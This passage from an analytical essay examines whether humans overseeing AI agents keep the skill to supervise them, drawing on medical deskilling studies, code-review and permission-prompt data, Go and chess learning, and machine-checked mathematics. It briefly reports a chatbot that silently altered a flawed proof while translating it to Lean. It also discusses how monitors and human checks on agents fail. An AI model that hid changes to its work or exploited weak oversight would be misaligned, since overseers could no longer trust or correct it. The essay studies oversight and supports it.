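By spring the rule is wrong, because it still sends patients to the doctor, who finds adenomas in 29 fewer of them than the machine would. The rule's guarantee is now false. A guarantee that the machine will do at least as well as the doctor does now would still be true, but it would guarantee finding adenomas in 224 patients instead of 284.

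The rule becomes wrong only if the doctor's rate drops by more than 3.1 points, and the Polish study's confidence interval for the drop starts at 1.6 points. A hospital that stopped deferring to its doctors as soon as it read the study could therefore also be making a mistake. It would do better to measure its own doctors' unaided rate regularly, as the algorithms that track an expert's accuracy require.

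### Results that point the other way

The best comparison so far found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study measured skill by the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

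| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but the two studies measured different things. Three of the six doctors got better and three got worse. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the gain had disappeared by the last period, so they hadn't learned much from it either.

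Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when each team tested the doctors. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. AI might therefore have a harmful effect that fades once doctors stop using it. The choice of measure could also matter. If doctors who are used to AI mostly overlook very small growths, counting only those of 5 mm or more would miss most of the effect.

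A small study of radiologists fits both ideas. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three senior radiologists to reread 980 chest scans that they had first read before using AI. The radiologists had originally reported nodules, small spots on the lung, in 37.8% of the scans. They reported them in 26.5% when they reread the scans just after stopping about 26 months of routine AI use, and in 43.2% three months later, still without AI. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 mm or less.

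Because the scans were identical each time, a change in patients can't explain this result. But nobody established which scans contained nodules, so some of the missing reports may have been false alarms that the radiologists were right to drop. The final figure is also well above the original one, which suggests that something other than skill affected their reports. The radiologists may have read more carefully for a study than on a working day, or remembered scans they had seen three months earlier.

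The evidence from Japan is harder to reconcile with a temporary effect. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. As in Poland, the doctors kept working both with and without it. Across 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI. Over three years, the doctors may also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

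Recent reviews are also inconclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the colonoscopy findings inconsistent. A permanent loss of skill after a few months of using AI looks unlikely. A temporary dip is more plausible but not established.

A temporary dip could still be serious for a system that relies on a mentor. The radiologists' figures were lowest just after the AI had gone, which is when a mentor would have to take over if a cyberattack or computer failure disabled the AI without notice. Anyone testing a mentor should therefore do it without warning, on a day when she expects to have help, because a test after weeks of unaided work could make her look better than she would be in an emergency.

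### Losing a skill and never having had it

All of these studies concern work the doctors already knew how to do. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decline, through disuse, of a skill somebody once had. By that definition there is always an earlier standard to compare with, such as the 28.4% in Poland, and in principle a simple remedy, restoring the practice the AI displaced. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. They regard a shift of skill from one task to another as harmless unless institutions fail to preserve what people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

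The clearest case of a lost skill comes from outside medicine and involves no AI. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Three months of automation may be too short to cause this kind of loss, even if ten years is long enough.

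People who have used AI since their training had no earlier unaided skill to lose, but they may still be able to work well without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish trainees taught with AI later had better quality measures in their own colonoscopies than those taught conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, but it is a reason not to assume that people who learn with AI can't work without it.

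A mentor facing a new kind of situation has a different problem from a doctor who has lost a skill. Suppose a future AI flags patches of bowel that look normal to every endoscopist but often become cancerous, and asks a doctor whether to remove one. No doctor has ever had the ability to judge this. Days with the AI switched off wouldn't help, because the doctor wouldn't notice the patch. The problem also wouldn't show up in the adenoma detection rate, which could stay at 28.4%.

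In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, a New York Times article in Spanish translation, the physician Robert Wachter asks whether lost skills matter, since new tools have often made old techniques unnecessary without harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm at one point in time, and it may perform worse as the world changes.

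Ahmad's reply is a good reason to keep doctors skilled, but that kind of supervision also requires knowledge they may never have had. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser warning that even experienced colleagues, once used to an AI that works well, might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Those radiologists could still read mammograms as well as ever, but they would also need to know how the new version goes wrong, which practice without the AI would not teach them.

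## Programmers who review code written by AI agents

Coding agents are language models that can edit files, run commands and test the results. The mentor is the programmer who approves what the agent does. A coding agent writes the code that its reviewers will later have to judge, so it is much closer to the agent that rebuilds the grid than to the AI in the colonoscopy studies, which didn't change the patients.

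Merging a change adds it to the codebase, the shared code that a product runs on and that later changes build on. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, says that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that, by the company's own account, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. In a note for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Kwa (2026) points out that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, but estimates that coding agents have still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Reviewers have to deal with all the code, however much each line is worth.

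### How accepted code makes the next review harder

Suppose a programmer has written a payment system of 50,000 lines herself and now uses an agent to extend it.

1. She asks for a new feature. The agent requests permission to run some commands, and perhaps asks which of two designs she prefers.
2. The agent proposes a change of 1,000 lines, known as a pull request. She reads some of it, sees that the tests pass, and approves.
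3. The change joins the codebase, which now contains 1,000 lines she knows only from that reading.
4. The next change relies on those lines, so she can't fully judge it without understanding them too.
5. A thorough check now takes longer, so she is more tempted to trust the agent's summary and the tests. If she does, she learns even less about the second change than about the first.

After 150 such changes, she has written only a quarter of the code. This is agent-caused shift, and it can happen without her losing any skill. She might still review her original 50,000 lines as well as ever. If she also stops writing code, her skill may fade, which would be mentor drift.

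The fifth step depends on her taking the easy option, but people often do. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task, and that they can now have an AI evaluate the code too.

When an agent writes code and the reviewer only skims it, there may be no person who can explain it, and the reviewer then has to ask an agent. Programmers on large teams have always reviewed code they didn't write, and nobody understands the whole of a big codebase, but on a human team the person who wrote each part can usually explain it.

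### What people do when the agent asks

A coding agent stops for a permission prompt when a fixed rule requires it, such as a rule to ask before every command, however confident the agent is. It may also stop because it is unsure, as the agents in the theorems do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, using Claude to classify why it had stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21% to get diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify vague instructions, in 12% to get missing passwords or access, and in 11% to get approval for an action. Users can clarify what they want or supply a password no matter how little of the code they understand, but they can only guess when choosing between designs they don't understand.

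Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still not be stopping at the right moments.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are monitoring actively and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But users interrupt only when they notice something, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how much they missed.

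The evidence on permission prompts is less encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. This proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

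The decline probably reflects waning attention rather than lost knowledge, since people don't forget within one session what a dangerous command looks like. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces most of these prompts. But a failure rate of 86% would still be high after a large adjustment for both.

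People are much less compliant when an agent shows them a plan, and reject 39% of plans. They may often be expressing a preference rather than catching a mistake, but they are at least reading the plans. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. A reviewer may still control the plan long after they have lost track of the code.

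### Who reviews AI-written changes

Programmers can review code more carefully in a pull request than at a permission prompt, but often no person comments on the pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61% received no review. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from AI agents and 10% only from people.

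These figures make human review look rarer for AI-written code than it is. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about the same share of each:

| In the same projects | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Reviewed by a person or an AI | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that weren't commands to AI agents or other tools | 66% | 94% |

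About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written changes. These figures show how people respond to AI-written code, but not how well they understand it. Telling an agent to fix something can involve real judgement, and some of the other comments merely say "thanks". Some project owners may also read a change carefully and merge it without comment.

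### How well people understand the code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested understanding more directly. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot's help. For a third, they only read a description of what it should do. The researchers then planted four or five errors in each program and asked the participants to find them without any tools.

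| Program | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, but only 34% of those they found in code they had produced with AI.

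If these rates applied to the payment system, its author would miss 11.5% of errors while all the code was her own. Once the agent had written three quarters of it, she would miss about 18% if she knew the agent's code as well as participants knew what they had written with AI, and about 28% if it was as unfamiliar to her as the third program was to them. In a real codebase she might miss many more, because errors can arise from the way distant parts interact, or fewer, because she would have more than four minutes to look for them.

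On such small tasks, using the AI seems worthwhile. It saved participants about ten minutes of writing and added 30 seconds of later checking. They could have spent some of that time testing the code, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in testing. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Many also didn't notice a gap in their understanding, with 18 of 33 saying they understood both programs equally well.

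Participants in that study had to handle the code themselves, because they pasted it from a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared using a chatbot with using an agent that edits the files itself. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. In half the experiment's arms, students used an agent, and in the others they used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with an agent produced more accurate pages but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit and read the agent's summaries. Those who pasted in the task description or automatically accepted edits understood their code least, though they may have been less interested from the start.

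Students who knew little about web programming submitted pages as accurate as the experts' when they used the agent, but they still understood the pages less well than the experts did. So a manager who judges reviewers by the code they deliver would have trouble telling which reviewers could step in when the agent fails.

When the students had to extend their pages without the agent, those who had used it earlier did slightly better overall because they started with better pages. After accounting for the difference in starting pages, they did worse. So an agent can leave someone with a better product but less ability to change it, and in a short experiment the quality of the product may matter more.

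### Learning something new with the agent's help

An agent may also use tools that its reviewer has never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

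Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned to find errors by running into more of them and fixing them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

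Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the AI. Four people who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the unaided group's average. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The study didn't assign these habits at random, and two people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that a reviewer can learn from an agent's code if she makes the effort. Go and chess players have learned from stronger programs in a similar way.

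### From a comprehension gap to an obsolete reviewer

These experiments show that people often understand code less well when AI writes it, at least when the tasks are small and comprehension is tested soon afterwards. Some smaller studies had conflicting results. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 participants that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

The loop in the payment example occurs only if two more things are true. Reviewers' understanding must keep falling as they accept more changes, and it must fall far enough that they miss serious faults they would once have caught. Programmers report something like this. According to Oertel and colleagues, a review of articles by practitioners found complaints of "cognitive debt", a gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand, which can build up unnoticed and make code harder to maintain.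 But complaints can't show how common the problem is, or whether it gets worse with each change.

To measure whether agents are changing code beyond what reviewers understand, researchers could follow the same reviewers for a year or two while agents extend their codebase, planting harmless errors in old and new code every few months. If the reviewers kept finding errors in the old code but missed more and more in the new, the cause would probably be the agents' changes to the codebase. If they missed more in both, they might have lost skill or attention. Existing studies are too short to distinguish these explanations. The worry that reviewers are becoming obsolete is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured whether they are.

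The loop might slow down if agents write code that is easier to read. Balepur and colleagues found that people understood simpler agent-written code better. According to Anthropic, many of its staff believe that Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025 but had roughly caught up by mid-2026. More readable code would help a reviewer with each line, though she would still have many more lines to review.

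### How laboratories describe human review

The Decoder reports that human code review has become Anthropic's new bottleneck, and the company's product lead for Claude Code told O'Reilly that the main constraint is now reviewing all the code. She found out about one change, merged by a colleague's agent, only because her own agent noticed it. The bottleneck is partly reassuring, since it means that work is still waiting for people to check it, but it also puts pressure on them to check faster.

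Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises companies to give every part of a codebase an owner, make sure that the owners are people, and require their approval for changes. This guarantees that a person approved each change. The guarantee is easy to keep, but it can easily become meaningless, because it holds even if that person no longer understands the code. A company could instead promise that someone who understood each change had approved it, but the approval records would not show if that promise became false.

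Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use as a safeguard, alongside automatic monitoring of Claude Code and of pull requests. The report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR, which had access to some private material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument as a whole, so its conclusion isn't evidence that the staff have become poor reviewers.

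### When another AI helps with the review

The most common response to these problems is to have AI check the code too. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused 143. The check didn't get worse as sessions went on.

The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of these. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so once such a check is in place, almost all the protection comes from it. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of those the check missed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot.

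After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Either way, people get the unusual or dangerous decisions after a long run of not having to decide anything, an arrangement Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

The results are more mixed when AI helps programmers read code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with or without an AI-written review. The AI's comments drew their attention to different places and helped them find more of the minor problems, but not more of the serious ones. The comments also didn't save them time or make them more confident. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) found that programmers without AI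 help fixed more errors correctly than those with it, although novices benefited. Models have improved a lot since then, so both results may understate what AI reviewers can do now.

An AI reviewer can catch things a person would miss. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change that would have stopped a service from verifying its users' identities. The automated review flagged it, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Anthropic chose this success story itself, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The fault was easy to overlook but obvious once pointed out, so the engineer could confirm it without having to trust the AI.

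When an AI review reports no problems, the engineer can't confirm it without redoing the whole review, so they have to trust the AI, and they will have to do so more often as the amount of code grows. In a staff survey, Anthropic found that its engineers used Claude most often for fixing errors and for learning about the codebase. If the same model writes the code, explains it and checks it, a single misunderstanding could affect all three, and the engineer might have no other source to compare them with. They would then have to judge the AI's reliability instead of the code's quality. That may be easier, since a company can plant known errors and count how many the AI finds, but it is a different job from the one the engineer trained for.

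### Tests and specifications

Reviewers can also check what a program does without reading its code. A test runs the program on an example and compares the result with the right answer. A formal specification is a precise description of what must be true for every possible input, and a proof-checking program can then confirm that the code satisfies it. The payment system's author could require that no customer ever pays twice for one order, without understanding the 150,000 lines the agent wrote.

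That works if the specification is right, and increasingly AI writes the specifications too. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell if such specifications are right. An assertion is a small piece of a specification that a computer checks while the program runs. In one example, a function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion skips every pair of equal numbers, which are as close together as numbers can be, yet it looks reasonable at first glance.

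In the study, 86 Python programmers read a series of functions with AI-written assertions and judged whether the assertions were correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases. Written explanations didn't help overall. People who saw poor explanations were less accurate than those who saw good ones, and more confident than those who saw none.

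If 90 of 100 assertions were correct, a programmer with these rates would accept about 67 of the correct ones and five of the ten wrong ones. The review would lower the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7%, but it would also reject 23 correct ones. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make people any better at finding the ones that remain.

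It therefore matters who writes the specification, and when. If the agent writes the tests along with the code, the reviewer may not understand the tests either. She could write the most important requirements herself before the agent starts, while she still knows the system well. Those requirements would still protect her customers from double charges long after she had lost track of the code. But if the agent later added features that made new faults possible, such as paying a refund in the wrong currency, she would need to understand those features well enough to add requirements that covered them.

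## Go and chess players who learned from stronger programs

Reviewers who lose track of an agent's code could in principle study it until they understood it. Go and chess players have studied stronger programs this way for years, and experts have improved even though the programs overturned much of what they believed about good play. This is the best evidence that a mentor need not fall behind permanently, but the players learned under conditions that are rare when running a power grid.

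### Go moves before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by 2017 players could study with other superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

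They scored the moves with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player actually made:

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97.

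Move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the move in each game where the sequence first differed from every earlier game on record. These new moves began to come earlier in the game. They had been 0.61 points worse than other moves, but were only about 0.09 points worse after the programs arrived. Other moves improved by 0.60 points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so this improvement adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning chance if the opponent doesn't improve too.

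The players seem to have learned something more general than the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues left out the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had already reached a sequence that nobody had played before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped. The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden change after quality had stayed flat for 66 years.

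### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

The Go study doesn't show which ideas the players learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach specific ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it considered and rejected. They called each pattern a concept. A later version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

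They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether the weaker version did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts passed both tests. Many of the others were probably noise, but the human players saw only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero had already learned.

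Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their score was the share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but only by a few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

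Much of what makes a program strong may be harder to pass on. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Explaining the network's play in terms that experts already know might therefore leave out much of what it does well.

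The players also didn't catch up with the programs. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters still failed to find its move about half the time. Professional Go players chose a different move from KataGo's about 60% of the time over the whole period, so a Go program that deferred to one of them would usually get a worse move. A mentor who is weaker than the agent is useful only if she has information the agent lacks, such as which actions are fatal.

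### Why the players could learn

The rules of Go and chess stayed the same, so what a professional learned in 2017 was still true in 2021. But what the veteran learns about the grid's forty controllers may be out of date once the agent adds another.

The players also found out quickly and reliably whether they were right. A game has a clear result, and a program can score any move, including moves nobody played. A doctor, by contrast, may not learn for years that a growth they missed has become cancer. The veteran would need a simulator to see how her other options would have turned out, and the simulator would cover only known faults. If she relied on the agent's own predictions instead, she might learn its mistakes too and become less able to notice them.

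A player who tried a strange opening and lost could start another game the next day, so players could safely experiment even when new moves were usually worse than familiar ones. The veteran can't experiment like this on a national grid. If she could, the agent could too, and it would need a mentor much less.

Finally, the players had time. The Go records cover more than five years after AlphaGo's victory, and although the programs kept getting stronger, the game stayed the same while people studied it. An agent that rebuilds part of the grid every month changes the grid while people are studying it, so Dai's worry about the speed of change applies more to the veteran than to Go players.

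The players also had the advantage of continued practice, because they studied with the programs but still made their own moves in tournaments. The veteran would need a similar arrangement, in which the agent regularly leaves some decisions to her.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has most of Go's advantages. Its rules are fixed, people can withdraw a mistaken proof, and computers can check proofs. But in 2026 AI began producing important results faster than mathematicians could absorb them, so the field gives some idea of how much it matters to have enough time.

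Experts can still learn quickly from an AI's result when it is manageable. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture.

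Other results are too numerous or too long for this. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers containing results from one of its models and has already retracted some because of mistakes. A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

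Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that the work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, and that the proof came out before its author had mastered a "massive neighbourhood" of the surrounding mathematics. Reading those pages at five minutes each, eight hours a day, would take about seven years, and five minutes is very little for a page of difficult mathematics.

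### What a proof checker can decide

Mathematicians nevertheless know that the proof is correct. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks the logic of the whole proof against basic axioms. People have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

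The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within a day. Their statement, which IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), lists four requirements:

- The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

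Computers can do nearly all the work for the last three. The first needed human experts to decide whether the code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this without understanding the proof, because the statement is only a few lines long and was already in Mathlib.

A proof checker can replace an expert's judgement about whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't establish that the accompanying explanation is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 when x is 0, although the polynomial equals 1 there. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the original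 argument was still wrong.

They found similar mismatches in a much more important result. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. According to one step in the paper, four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a certain quantity. The closest steps in the Lean proof use five and reach a weaker conclusion by a different calculation.

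Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof doesn't show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem holds either way, but anyone studying the paper to learn how the proof works is relying on an argument that no machine has checked. A mentor who relied on explanations in Kosoy's diary could be in the same position, even if a computer had verified that the agent's plan would work.

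A checker also can't determine which theorems are worth proving. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that pursuing it blindly now harms the field. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* made a similar point. Nautilus gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors had to ask the right question before they had anything to prove.

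Engineers could use the same kind of tool on the grid, for example to prove that no single fault can spread through all forty controllers. This would relieve the veteran of a judgement she can no longer make. But the proof would apply to a mathematical model of the grid, and a real transformer may not behave like the model. Somebody would also have to decide which faults to rule out and how much extra cost or lost capacity to accept. Checking the proof wouldn't settle either question, and the veteran may not know enough about the new grid to decide them well.

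### Authors who have to explain their papers

Theoretical computer scientists are trying to preserve human understanding more directly. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says AI has made it much easier to write papers about important problems without understanding the problems or the area. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

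STOC 2027 requires every paper to have a video in which at least one of its authors explains it. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. The author must appear in the recording, and the talk must reflect the authors' own understanding. Authors may use AI to do the research and prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

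The organisers also limited each author to five papers. They had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, but STOC's public list shows 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is modest for a rough check on whether somebody understands each paper.

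The video tests whether the person who takes responsibility for the work can explain it, which a software company's approval records don't test. A programmer could give a similar talk before merging an agent's largest changes. The test would be incomplete, because someone can explain the main idea of a proof or a program and still miss a serious mistake in it. STOC calls its new rules experiments, and authors won't hear whether their papers are accepted until February 2027.

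A rule like this delays results until people catch up. Mathematicians can usually accept the delay, since a theorem will still be true next year. On the grid, the veteran would have to give her explanation before the agent installed the controllers.

### When the mentor improves but the agent has stopped asking

A mentor who learns from the agent violates the fixed-mentor assumption just as much as one who gets worse. Her answers are now better than the agent expects, but they can help only if the agent asks for them, and under most of the theorems the share of decisions it brings to her shrinks towards zero.

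Suppose the veteran spends a year studying the controllers, which raises her chance of handling a certain kind of fault correctly from 40% to 90%. The fault occurs 20 times a year, but the agent now asks her about only one in a hundred, so on average she uses her new skill once every five years. If the agent handles these faults correctly 70% of the time, it makes about six mistakes a year, while she would make two if she handled them all.

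The pessimistic agent has some protection against this. If its hypotheses include a mentor who learns, the benchmark rises as she improves, and the agent must eventually do about as well as she now can, though this could take a very long time. Plaut and colleagues' agent could benefit more slowly, because it never discards her old answers.

Engineers could deal with much of this by telling the agent when its mentor has retrained. It could then discard her old answers about the faults she has studied and ask her about those faults more often for a few months. Where a mistake could be permanent, she could answer the same questions on a simulator first. The agent would ask more questions than is ideal under the theorems, but it would find out what she had learned, and she would get some practice using it.
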